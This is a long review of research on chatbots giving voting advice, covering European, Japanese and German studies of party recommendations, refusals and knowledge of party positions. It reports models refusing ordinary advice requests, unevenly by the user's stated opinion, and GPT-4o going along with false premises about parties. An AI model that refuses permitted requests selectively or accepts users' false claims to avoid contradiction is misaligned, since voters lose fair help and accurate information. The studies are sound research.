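The chatbots were more balanced. Both refused to answer some questions, and how often they refused varied by country and, for ChatGPT, by how the researchers accessed it. In the remaining answers, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than polls and past results would predict, but no more than media coverage would. The radical right did not dominate Copilot's answers in the same way. Both chatbots mentioned green parties more than most benchmarks would predict, and more than the search engines did. ChatGPT mentioned the mainstream left, the mainstream right and the radical left less than the benchmarks would predict, but these differences were not statistically significant.

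Damião and colleagues write that neither media attention nor political support fully explains the excess for the radical right, in search engines or in ChatGPT. Their figures support this for Google but not for ChatGPT, whose excess disappears when the benchmark is media coverage. A model that learned from news would be expected to give each party about as much attention as the news does. The match is only suggestive, because the news items dated from the two months before the election and ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, could not have learned from them. For news to explain the match, earlier coverage would need to have had a similar balance.

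The questions may have produced part of the pattern. One of the four was "What are the European Parliament parties?", and a good answer lists each of the outgoing Parliament's seven political groups once. Two of the seven (Conservatives and Reformists, Identity and Democracy) counted as radical right, so a complete and neutral list would give that bloc 29 percent of the mentions, although the two groups won only 18 percent of the seats in 2019. The Greens would get 14 percent of the mentions for 10 percent of the seats. These are the two blocs that ChatGPT mentioned too often. This explanation is incomplete, because a full list would also overrepresent the radical left, which ChatGPT mentioned less than expected. It also can't explain the results for Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, where more than half of all mentions went to the radical right.

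Damião and colleagues suggest that alignment tuning and manual moderation may explain the refusals and the attention to green parties. This is very plausible for the refusals but a guess for the Greens. The sample is small, with 128 answers across five countries, two chatbots and four questions, or about three per combination and fewer once refusals are removed. The combined total for the European and American tests is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 205 in one place and 174 in another.

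Copilot had live web access, and both it and its search engine, Bing, belong to Microsoft. In the American part of the audit, the issues in Copilot's answers closely resembled those in Bing's results. In Europe, however, Bing's results favoured the radical right more than Copilot's answers did. If that holds in a larger sample, a chatbot does not simply pass on the slant of the pages it finds. It also selects which pages to open and what to take from them, and tuning can affect both choices.

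## Japan 2026: left-leaning voters sent to the Communist Party

The Hungarian and Dutch tests gave chatbots a voter's complete set of opinions. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) instead gave them one opinion at a time in Japan and measured how much a single sentence about nuclear power or married couples' surnames changed the advice. Miyazaki and Hall ran the experiment in the week before the Lower House election of 8 February 2026. Most left-leaning opinions made the models much more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party (JCP), even when other parties held the same position.

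The JCP is a small party, with about 0.9 percent of Lower House seats according to Hall (2026), *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which is conservative despite its name, rose from 198 seats to 316, according to *The Untold Story of Japan's Election* (2026). Voters had little time to compare programmes because the prime minister called the election four days before the 13-day campaign began, and the parties released their manifestos only days before the vote. Some people turned to chatbots. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* reports that the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun counted 4,700 posts in January that asked Grok, the chatbot on X, about the election.

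### One opinion per voter

The experiment covered the party-list vote, in which eleven parties competed. Each prompt was in Japanese and described the user as a man or a woman from an urban or rural area in one of eleven regions. It listed all the parties, told the model to search the web for the latest news, and asked it to choose one party for the user.

In 24 of the 25 policy conditions, the user also named the issue that mattered most to them and gave a one- or two-sentence opinion on it. These conditions covered twelve issues, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion. The remaining condition, the control, contained no opinion.

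Miyazaki and Hall combined two genders, two kinds of area, eleven regions and 25 policy conditions into 1,100 profiles. They submitted every profile daily for a week to GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched posts on X. They also queried an older model, GPT-4o Mini, but technical errors limited it to five days. Of the 36,300 queries in total, 1.4 percent returned errors.

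The prompt listed the parties, so the models, unlike ChatGPT in Hungary, did not have to recall them. But one opinion is rarely enough to identify one party. A voting advice application would report a tie, while these models had to choose one party.

### How to read the effects

Miyazaki and Hall estimated the effect of each opinion with a linear regression. For a given model and party, an answer counts as 1 if it names the party and 0 if it doesn't. The regression compares the average for profiles with a given opinion to the average for profiles with no opinion, holding gender, area, region and date constant. Every opinion appears equally often with every gender, area and region, so the result is almost the same as the difference between the percentages of answers that name the party in the two groups.

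For example, GPT-5 Mini named the JCP in 7.3 percent of its control answers. For users with the left-leaning opinion that Japan should keep Article 9, the clause of its constitution that renounces war, that share rose by an estimated 65.8 percentage points, to about 73 percent. The margin of error for the increase was about 6 points.

Part of that effect comes from refusals in the control answers. GPT-5 Mini refused to choose a party in 55.3 percent of them, and each refusal counts as 0 for every party. Among the control answers that named a party, the JCP's share was about 16 percent. With that share as the baseline, the effect would still be very large, at about 57 points.

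The user's background mattered much less. The models recommended the LDP to women less often than to men, by 0.5 to 7 points depending on the model, and the difference between urban and rural users was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

### What the models recommended without an opinion

When the user gave no opinion, three of the five models, counting Grok's two search setups separately, named the LDP far more often than any other party. GPT-4o Mini named it in 47.7 percent of answers, Grok with web search alone in 49.8 percent, and Grok with X added in 40.7 percent. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused most of these requests and named the LDP in less than 5 percent of answers. Every model except GPT-5 Mini named the JCP in 1.6 percent of answers or less. These results are evidence against a general preference for the left, although they rest on only 216 to 306 answers per model.

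All the models rarely recommended the far-right Sanseito or Team Mirai, though both parties did well in the election. Team Mirai was founded in May 2025 and won 11 seats nine months later. The training data of GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini ended before the party was founded. This resembles the case of Tisza in Hungary, except that here the prompt named the party and the models could search for information about it. Sanseito was founded in 2020, so its age doesn't explain why the models rarely recommended it.

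### What changed when the user gave an opinion

For seven of the left-leaning opinions, the next table shows how often each model recommended the JCP to users with that opinion. Each figure is the model's control rate plus the effect of the opinion. The party positions come from a Yomiuri Shimbun questionnaire that Miyazaki and Hall reproduce in their appendix, whereas Attia and Chudziak used manifestos in their test. The second column is a baseline that splits recommendations evenly among the parties that gave the same answer to the questionnaire. If the JCP was one of three such parties, its baseline is a third.

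| Left-leaning opinion | JCP's share in an even split | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok, web | Grok, web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Article 9 | 33% | 55% | 73% | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Spend less on defence | 50% | 59% | 73% | 71% | 76% | 87% |
| Keep the number of seats in parliament | 33% | 17% | 80% | 76% | 84% | 62% |
| Move away from nuclear power | 25% | 75% | 35% | 33% | 92% | 67% |
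| Allow separate surnames in marriage | 17% | 10% | 55% | 45% | 30% | 46% |
| Ban corporate donations | 14% | 34% | 92% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Accept more foreign workers | 33% | 1% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Grok over-recommended the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) most clearly on corporate donations. Seven of the eleven parties wanted to ban them, including the far-right Sanseito, yet Grok recommended the JCP to almost every supporter of a ban. Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing populist party, and the Social Democratic Party agreed with the JCP on the constitution, the number of seats, nuclear power, surnames and donations. On defence, the Social Democrats agreed with the JCP and Reiwa did not answer. Miyazaki and Hall found no issue on which the JCP alone held the left-leaning position.

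A baseline that accounted for party size, rather than assuming an even split, might favour the JCP over the even smaller Social Democrats on the constitution. But it would make the results on donations look worse, because much larger parties agreed with the ban.

Some left-leaning opinions rarely led to the JCP. The opinion on foreign workers began with the claim that labour shortages were bankrupting companies, and Grok and GPT-5 Mini named the LDP in about three-quarters of their answers to it. This is an employer's argument, which seems to be why they chose the LDP even though the researchers had labelled the opinion left-wing. Users who wanted no consumption tax on food also rarely got the JCP. The party favoured a permanent cut or abolition of the tax, while the LDP and three other large parties favoured a limited cut, which may fit this opinion better.

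The JCP's average share of the models' advice across all twelve left-leaning opinions ranged from 29 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 61 percent for Grok with web search. The LDP's average share for right-leaning opinions ranged from 31 to 45 percent. The models therefore concentrated their advice on one party at least as heavily for left-leaning opinions as for right-leaning ones, even though the LDP won two-thirds of the seats and the JCP won almost none.

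In the Netherlands, the chatbots that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tested directed voters to the largest party on each side. In Japan, the largest alternative left of centre was the Centrist Reform Coalition, formed by a merger of two older parties only weeks before the election. The models' training data could not have contained much about it, which may be one reason they did not recommend it the way the Dutch chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA. The party also gave no clear position on the constitution. But the Social Democrats, under their present and former names, have been part of Japanese politics since 1945, so a lack of history does not explain why the models didn't recommend them.

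### Posts from X

The two versions of Grok differ only in whether they search X, so comparing them isolates the effect of X posts. Searching X moved the advice slightly left. The LDP's overall share fell by 1.4 points and the JCP's by 1.0, while Reiwa gained 1.9 points, Team Mirai 0.7, the Social Democrats 0.6, the Centrist Reform Coalition 0.5 and the right-wing Conservative Party 0.4.

Americans commonly view X as a right-leaning platform, which would suggest the opposite result. Miyazaki and Hall suggest that Grok has a more varied set of posts to draw on in Japan because X is popular there among candidates of every persuasion, but they did not analyse the posts.

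Adding X changed the JCP's share more on single issues than in total, because most of the changes cancel out across the twelve issues. It reduced the party's share among opponents of nuclear power from 92 to 67 percent, and raised it among supporters of separate surnames from 30 to 46 percent. Posts can evidently change Grok's choice of party.

### Refusals on the left and on the right

GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party to 21.1 percent of users with right-leaning opinions and 16.4 percent of users with left-leaning ones. Gemini refused 66 percent of control requests but almost none that included an opinion of either kind. GPT-4o Mini refused 0.5 percent of all requests and Grok none.

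Immigration accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5 Mini's refusal rates for right-leaning and left-leaning opinions. It refused 37.9 percent of users who opposed more foreign workers and 37.2 percent of those who wanted stricter rules for permanent residency. On the other ten issues, its refusal rate for right-leaning opinions averaged about 18 percent, close to the rate for left-leaning ones. The refusals seem to be triggered more by statements that link foreigners to crime or lost jobs than by conservative opinions in general. The experiment can't show whether they result from a company rule or the model's training.

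Even so, a user who wants fewer foreign workers is more likely to get no advice, while one who wants easier settlement for foreigners gets a recommendation, usually for the JCP.

### The party with an open newspaper

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence on the JCP mainly to which sources the models can access. The party publishes a daily newspaper, Shimbun Akahata ("Red Flag"), on its own website, which is free to read and open to the crawlers that collect pages for AI companies. Akahata carries signed editorials and reports on parliament, defence and the cost of living, and its pages look like those of a commercial newspaper.

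Commercial publishers have reasons to keep bots out, since chatbots that summarise their articles take away readers. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which bots may visit which pages of a website, but it works only if the bot's operator respects it. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) calls such measures an effective aid and asks AI companies to respect them. If they do, the argument goes, a chatbot searching for Japanese political news will find plenty of text from one party and little from independent reporters.

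The models' citations seem to support this. The JCP's site was the second most cited for both GPT-5 Mini (3,637 links) and Grok with web search (2,929), and the third most cited for Grok with X (2,734). Party websites were the main type of source in 42.2 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 12.9 percent for national newspapers. Gemini included links in only 0.1 percent of its answers, so its sources are unknown.

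Miyazaki and Hall then tested whether models can tell party publicity from journalism. They gave four models 30 web addresses and asked them to label each one as news media or public relations. The list contained seven newspapers and news agencies, six television networks, the news pages of all eleven parties, and six decoys, such as a pop group and a university. Each model labelled the list 100 times with web search on and 100 times with it off, in a different order each time. The models recognised the newspapers and broadcasters almost perfectly but often labelled some party pages as news, and web search did not reliably help.

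Labeling Akahata as news is not clearly wrong, since it is a newspaper, though it belongs to the JCP. A well-informed person might call it news and still treat its praise of the party with caution. The test covered only the label, so it did not measure how much weight a model gives the page when recommending a party.

### Did the newspapers really shut the models out?

The citation data fit less well with the claim that the models could not read newspapers. With web search, Grok used national newspapers as its main type of source in 48 percent of answers. It cited Nikkei, a leading business daily, 5,922 times, twice as often as the JCP's site. Yet Grok recommended the JCP to left-leaning users about as often as GPT-5 Mini, which relied much more on party pages. If party pages were the main cause, Grok should have recommended the JCP less often.

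Bots may also get through the barriers. Asia News Network's *Japan newspaper group calls on AI companies to get permission* (2025) reports that only some of the association's members had set up technical measures and that some AI services ignored those measures. Nikkei and another national daily, the Asahi Shimbun, are suing the AI search company Perplexity for about 2.2 billion yen each. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that they accuse it of ignoring their robots.txt files. Because Grok linked to Nikkei, it is hard to describe the newspaper as absent from Grok's sources. The link doesn't prove that Grok read the whole article, since a search service may supply only a headline and a few lines.

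Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge this in the body of their paper, where they warn about what would happen if publishers enforced their restrictions broadly. Later summaries are less careful. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) presents the blocking as an established part of the cause. In Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Hall says all major Japanese outlets have blocked AI models.

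The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a model might choose a party first and then cite its website to justify the choice. Grok with web search recommended the JCP about 2,250 times and linked to its site 2,929 times, so nearly all of those links could come from answers that recommended it. Comparing what the models read before they chose would be more informative than counting links in finished answers.

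Evidence from another subject suggests that when Japanese news outlets block AI bots, their reporting appears less often in AI answers. JIIA's *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026), a study for a Tokyo foreign-policy institute, examines how nine models answered questions on 15 disputes between Japan and China. Furuta's *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* ("Are AI answers based on China's claims or Japan's?", 2026) reports that the English answers cited 8,471 sources. Only 99 of these came from 19 leading Japanese newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters, while 690 came from Chinese state media and party newspapers. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, blocks AI bots and received nine citations.

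Kazuki Jinnai, who wrote the study, gave an economic reason for the imbalance in an interview for Furuta (2026), *日本は「土俵にいない」* ("Japan is 'not in the ring'"). Party newspapers and state media have other income and exist to be read, so they can let bots in. Independent publishers depend on selling their reporting, so they are under more pressure to keep bots out. The same reasoning would apply to any party that publishes a lot of free text, whatever its country or politics.

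Jinnai's results also show that a source can be cited often without determining the answer. Japanese government pages were cited in 24.4 percent of the English answers about official visits to the Yasukuni war shrine, yet 86.7 percent of those answers agreed with the Chinese position. On the disputed Senkaku Islands, more than 60 percent cited the Japanese government and almost none agreed with China.

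### The same questions without search

To test the retrieval explanation directly, Miyazaki and Hall gave the 1,100 profiles to four of their original models again on 11 March, with and without web search. Six days later, they ran a smaller version of the test on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest models from the four companies at the time. The table shows how much left-leaning opinions, taken together, increased the JCP's share compared with the control. For the first four models, the figures with search come from the week before the election.

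| Model | End of training data | Effect with search (points) | Effect without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | +29 | about the same or slightly larger |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | +53 | much smaller |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +48 | much smaller |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | not disclosed | +60 | about the same or slightly larger |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | +56 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | between +39 and +60 | refused 96 of 100 requests |
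| Grok 4.20 | not disclosed | +46 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | +43 | +42 |

The effect kept the same direction in all four original models, though it became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It held in the other two original models and in the three stronger models that gave enough answers. So in five of the seven models, the effect did not require reading Akahata while answering.

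These findings match the citation data for two of the models. GPT-5 Mini relied most on party websites, and much of the effect disappeared without search, so the retrieval explanation is plausible for this model. Grok relied mainly on newspapers, and the effect persisted without search. In the appendix, Miyazaki and Hall conclude that the pattern seems to be a structural feature of the models and not a product of web search. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they trace the pattern to the JCP's open website and the blocked newspapers.

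The retests have weaknesses. They took place after the election, when models with search could find the result. The control condition was also small, with 44 requests per model on 11 March. With search on, GPT-5 Mini recommended the JCP 25 points less often to users with right-leaning opinions than to users with no opinions. Because a share can't be negative, the model must have recommended the JCP to at least 25 percent of users with no opinions, up from 7 percent before the vote. Every effect is measured against this control, so a change in the control alone can make an effect look smaller or larger.

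The test of the stronger models was even smaller. It left out the regions and used 100 requests per model with search and 100 without, of which only four contained no opinion. The 48 left-leaning requests are enough to show that these models also favoured the JCP, but too few to rule out a moderate effect of search.

### What remains for training data and tuning

Turning search off does not remove Akahata from a model's training data. If AI companies collected years of its articles for pretraining but could collect fewer from commercial newspapers, a model might associate opposition to nuclear power or constitutional change with the JCP even without searching the web. The open-website argument would then be a version of the data-coverage explanation.

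Newspapers' blocking of OpenAI's crawler probably had little effect on this in GPT-4o Mini, because the model's training data ended in October 2023, about two months after OpenAI published instructions for blocking the crawler. Paywalls could have limited newspaper text earlier, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of each source the training data contains.

Ordinary news coverage could also have produced the association. The JCP has campaigned on several of these issues for decades, and reporters often mention it when they write about opposition to them. A model that picks the party most closely associated with an opinion will name the JCP repeatedly, even if the association with the Social Democrats is only slightly weaker. The espionage law is a possible example. The Social Democrats' manifesto explicitly opposed such a law, while the manifesto summary that Miyazaki and Hall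 used had no statement from the JCP. Four of the five models still sent at least two-thirds of the law's opponents to the JCP, and the fifth sent more than half. The models may have drawn on other sources for the JCP's position.

As Miyazaki and Hall argue, tuning by one company cannot explain a pattern that appears in models from several. But the companies use similar methods of alignment tuning, which could have similar effects. The experiment included no base models, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning. The control results are evidence against a simple version of the alignment-tuning explanation, because tuning that made models favour the left in general should also have changed their answers to users who gave no opinion.

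### The order of the parties and the wording of the opinions

Miyazaki and Hall listed the parties in the same order in every prompt, with the LDP first, the JCP fifth, Reiwa sixth and the Social Democrats ninth. Language models can favour options because of their place in a list, and the two shuffled the web addresses in their labelling test for this reason.

The order of the list could matter most when the JCP ties with parties further down. On the constitution, defence, the number of seats and nuclear power, the JCP was the first party listed with the matching position. A model that read down the list and stopped at the first match would choose the JCP on all four issues.

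The other issues show that list order can't be the whole explanation. The Centrist Reform Coalition was second in the list and supported both separate surnames and a ban on corporate donations. Japan Innovation, which was third, also supported the ban. Most of the models still named the JCP far more often than an even split would predict. On foreign workers, the Centrist Reform Coalition again agreed with the user, but Grok and GPT-5 Mini mostly chose the LDP. List position may therefore increase the JCP's lead over Reiwa and the Social Democrats, but it doesn't explain the JCP's lead over parties higher in the list. Rerunning the experiment with the parties in random order would show how much list position adds.

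The wording of the opinions raises a similar problem, because the researchers wrote them and some closely resemble a campaign message. The one on Article 9, for instance, describes a "peace constitution" that came from reflection on the war. The wording could contribute to what the models have in common, which is Miyazaki and Hall's main finding. It can't explain differences between models because, as they point out, all the models received the same wording. Testing several paraphrases of each opinion, including some in the language of Reiwa or the Social Democrats, would show whether the models responded to the position or to the phrasing.

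### What access to newspapers could change

Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta and two other companies, proposes that news publishers negotiate access with AI companies instead of blocking them. Hall also wants election commissions or nonpartisan organisations to publish party positions in a standard format that chatbots can read, much as European voting advice applications already collect them. Better access to live news might change the advice of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but most of the other models named the JCP even without search. A table of party positions would at least show a model that seven parties support a ban on corporate donations, but the model would still have to report the tie instead of choosing one party.

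News publishers are moving towards more control over how AI uses their content. Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Urges Rules on AI Search Services* reports that their association asked the Japanese government for such rules in April 2026. In November, ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would support a single robots.txt signal that lets websites refuse the use of their content for AI training. The signal doesn't cover live search. If newspapers adopt it widely and party websites don't, future models could learn even more about Japanese politics from the parties themselves during training, even if they can still find newspaper articles when they search.

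## Germany: knowledge of party positions and advice to real voters

A chatbot can recommend the wrong party because it has the parties' positions wrong or because it compares them badly with the voter's opinions. The tests in Hungary, the Netherlands and Japan looked mainly at the recommendation, so they could not fully separate these two causes. Researchers in Germany have tested knowledge and advice separately. Several groups asked models for parties' positions, and a November 2026 study gave Gemini the opinions of more than 6,000 people who had voted in the February 2025 federal election.

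The conservative CDU/CSU and the social democratic SPD are Germany's traditional parties of government. The Greens, the free-market FDP and the left-wing Die Linke also have decades of parliamentary history. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) entered the federal parliament in 2017 and came second in the 2025 election with 20.8 percent of the vote. Sahra Wagenknecht and other former members of Die Linke founded the BSW in January 2024. It combines left-wing economic policies with strict limits on immigration, and it narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold in 2025.

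### The parties' own answers

All the German knowledge tests use the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application that the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) publishes before major elections. According to bpb's *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?* ("How does the Wahl-O-Mat work?"), it has 38 statements, which every party on the ballot may answer with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". Users have the same three options and can also skip a statement.

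A party gets one point when its answer is the same as the user's, half a point when only one of the two is neutral, and nothing when the two contradict each other. Its match is its points divided by the maximum possible. With 30 identical answers, four half-point answers and four contradictions, a party scores 32 out of 38, or 84 percent. bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) ("calculation model") also counts a statement double if the user marks it as important and leaves it out if the user skips it.

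These positions are useful to researchers because the parties supplied them directly, so no expert or coder had to interpret a manifesto. But the parties know that voters will see their answers, which may influence the positions they give.

### A third of the answers wrong

The largest test comes from Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, who work for Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company. They collected 4,788 answers that 64 parties gave before the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. They then gave 39 models a statement, a party and an election year, all in German, and asked for the party's answer. Each model got each question once. These are the ten best results:

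| Model | Country or region of developer | Size | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | large | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | United States | small | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | United States | large | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | large | 66.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Europe | medium | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | United States | large | 62.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | United States | medium | 61.9% |
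| Mistral Large 3 | Europe | large | 61.0% |
| SauerkrautLM Mixtral 8x7B | Europe | medium | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | China | medium | 60.1% |

A program that always answered "agree" would score 47.5 percent, because the parties agreed with that share of the statements. The best models scored about 20 points higher but still got a third of the answers wrong. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

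Larger models generally scored higher, although GPT-4o Mini was an exception. European models had no advantage. *MÖVE* (2026), a longer paper on the same benchmark by Dalerci and colleagues, reports a median of about 59 percent for medium-sized and large European models and 31 percent for small ones, slightly worse than picking one of the three answers at random.

Neither paper breaks the results down by party, party size or year, which matters a lot for the data-coverage explanation. The 4,788 answers make exactly 126 sets of 38, so the average party appears in about two of the four elections. The seven parties introduced above can account for at most 25 of those sets, or a fifth, so most of the benchmark is about parties that few voters could name. A score of 67 percent could mean 85 percent for the seven well-known parties and 63 percent for the rest, or 55 percent and 70 percent.

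A breakdown by year would be just as useful. GPT-4o Mini, for example, was trained too early to have seen the answers for 2025. If it did much worse on that election than on the three before it, the missing data would be a likely cause, but if it did equally well, it was probably inferring answers from each party's general direction instead of remembering them.

*Polistemics* (2026) tests language models as sources of political information and compares German parties. It traces the recurring differences between the parties mainly to four criteria, including how well an answer represents the party's position and whether the model falls back on what it learned in training.

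### Weakest on the parties of government

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *GermanPartiesQA*, also compared parties, and their result fits poorly with a simple version of the data-coverage explanation. In January 2025, they tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere on 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten state elections and one federal election. They asked the models whether a party had answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each statement, and counted only exact matches. GPT-4o was the most accurate and Cohere's Command the least. Accuracy was particularly low for the SPD and the CDU/CSU, the two parties with the longest record in government and probably the most press coverage.

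Models may have scored lower on the SPD and the CDU/CSU because these parties' positions are harder to guess. This is a likelier explanation than the amount of text about each party, which should have put these two on top. A model can infer many of the AfD's answers from its opposition to immigration alone, and many of Die Linke's from its support for more public spending. The SPD and the CDU/CSU often take positions in between, which may depend on a coalition or on the state. The SPD may answer differently in Berlin than in Saxony-Anhalt, and most of the elections in the test were state elections.

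The BSW does not appear in these results because it did not take part in any of the 11 elections.

### When the user is a politician

Batzner and colleagues also asked the models to answer the statements themselves, and used the Wahl-O-Mat's scoring rule to compare their answers with each party's. The table gives the percentage agreement for the newest model from each company.

| Party | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Claude 3 Sonnet |
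|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 71.7 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Greens | 75.8 | 70.0 | 63.4 |
| SPD | 71.4 | 70.9 | 60.5 |
| CDU/CSU | 49.8 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| FDP | 49.7 | 54.0 | 52.9 |
| AfD | 34.6 | 41.3 | 45.8 |

All three models leaned left. Claude 3 Sonnet seems to have leaned least, partly because of the half points given for neutral answers. A model that answers "neutral" to everything gets at least 50 percent agreement with every party. When only identical answers counted, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement fell to 27.0 percent with the Greens and 5.5 percent with the AfD, so it mostly avoided taking sides.

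The researchers then added an identity to the prompt. One version began "I am" and gave the name, party, gender, year of birth and education of the leader of a parliamentary group. With the CDU/CSU leader's identity, GPT-4o's agreement with the CDU/CSU rose by more than 24 points, to about 74 percent. The shift was more than 12 points for Command R+ and little more than 2 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Agreement with the FDP and the AfD also rose, while agreement with the three parties on the left fell.

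Another version of the prompt began "You are" and told the model to answer as the politician. The results were almost the same, so Batzner and colleagues object to calling the shift sycophancy, which means flattering the user. They prefer to speak of steerability, which means how far the prompt can move a model's answers. If a model gives the same answers when it plays a politician as when it talks to one, the answers alone cannot show that it is trying to please anybody.

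The shift had limits. Answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed more with the CDU/CSU and the FDP than with the AfD even when the prompt named the leader of the AfD's parliamentary group. On Character.ai, a platform for chatting with invented or imitated characters, the most popular imitation of AfD co-leader Alice Weidel had more than 150,000 interactions. Its answers agreed with the AfD's official positions only 58 percent of the time.

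A party leader's name is a much stronger cue than most voters would give, so little can be inferred about ordinary conversations from the size of these shifts. But the shifts do show that a model's lean is a poor guide to the answers a particular user will get. GPT-4o's answers were far from the CDU/CSU's positions when it had no information about the user, but close to them after it was given five facts about a conservative.

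### False claims that GPT let pass

Voters also come to chatbots with mistaken ideas about parties. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested whether models correct these mistakes. They took the positions of Die Linke, the SPD, the CDU/CSU and the AfD from the Wahl-O-Mat for the June 2024 European election and reversed them. They then put each false position into a question about something else. For example, they asked whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. A good answer would point out that the CDU/CSU does not want this.

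Each model answered each of these 882 loaded questions three times. Seven people judged whether the model had rejected the false claim, gone along with it or answered too vaguely to tell. GPT-4o rejected 38 percent of the claims and went along with 41 percent. Two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected 21 percent and 10 percent.

To test GPT-4o's knowledge of party positions, Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked it yes-or-no questions about whether each party was for or against each proposal. GPT-4o answered 89.5 percent of these questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6 percent when it was no. Mistral also tended to agree. The researchers compare this tendency to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face.

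GPT-4o was much more likely to contradict a false claim about the AfD than a false claim about any other party. In the next table, GPT "fully knew" a position if it correctly answered all six direct questions about that position. The shares of questions about such positions are estimates based on the percentages in the study's appendix.

| Party | False claims rejected | False claims accepted | Questions about positions GPT fully knew | Rejected all three times when GPT fully knew the position |
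|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 60.5% | 22.5% | about two-thirds | 57% |
| Die Linke | 39.9% | 40.9% | about half | 52% |
| SPD | 26.0% | 51.1% | about 30% | 50% |
| CDU/CSU | 26.1% | 50.9% | about a quarter | 46% |

GPT's knowledge of the parties' positions explains much of this difference. GPT fully knew far more of the AfD's positions than of the other parties', and where it fully knew the position, it was only slightly more likely to defend the AfD's record than Die Linke's. Overall, it rejected the claim in all three answers for about 44 percent of the AfD questions and 21 percent of the others, a gap of 23 points. If it had treated the AfD like the other parties at each level of knowledge, the AfD's figure would have been about 36 percent, so knowledge would account for roughly 15 of those points.

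Of the other 8 points, about 5 come from positions that GPT fully knew and about 3 from positions that it knew less well. The parties differed most where GPT had got only two or three of the six direct answers right. In these cases, it still rejected the claim all three times in 25 percent of questions about the AfD, compared with 8 percent for the CDU/CSU and zero for the SPD and Die Linke. Lachenmaier and colleagues conclude that GPT generally tends to reject claims about the AfD, regardless of how well it knows the party's positions. But the 25 percent figure seems to rest on 24 questions about just four statements, so it is weak evidence.

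The researchers doubt that the tendency is a political bias against the AfD. People contradict each other more readily on controversial subjects, and GPT may have learned this from its training text. The higher rejection rate for Die Linke fits that explanation. The researchers also note that the AfD is further from the CDU/CSU than Die Linke is from the SPD, and they do not know how GPT would treat an outsider party on the far left.

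The researchers also did not analyse the answers they collected to loaded questions with true assumptions. Those answers would show whether GPT is unusually likely to contradict any claim about the AfD, true or false, or is better at recognising false claims about the AfD than about the CDU/CSU or the SPD.

The answers to the direct questions also support the finding in *GermanPartiesQA* that GPT-4o is least reliable on the positions of the two traditional governing parties, even though the election and method were different.

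### Gemini advises 6,022 voters

Good voting advice requires more than knowledge of single party positions. Real voters often agree with one party on taxes and another on immigration, but the voter profiles used in Hungary and the Netherlands each fitted one party, and those used in Japan contained at most one opinion. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) studied the whole task of advising voters, using real people's opinions.

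The opinions came from the German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic survey, which questioned 7,337 people after the 2025 election. Atkinson and Saproza, political scientists at LUISS University in Rome, kept the 6,022 who said that they had voted. The survey asked for a position from 1 to 11 on three issues:

- lower taxes or more social services
- easier or stricter immigration
- priority for the climate or for economic growth

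It also asked how important each issue was to the respondent, from 1 to 5.

The researchers uploaded this information to Gemini 3 Flash in tables of 20 voters and asked it to fill in which party each person should vote for. They left out age, gender, education and the party the person had actually chosen. They did not list the parties or describe their positions, so Gemini had to supply both.

For comparison, they calculated how well each of seven parties fitted each voter. Their measure, which they call congruence, is

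congruence = −Σ (importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

where Σ means adding up the three issues and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Perfect agreement gives 0, and worse matches give larger negative numbers. The party positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, with its scales shifted to run from 1 to 11. The party with the highest congruence is the expert rule's recommendation.

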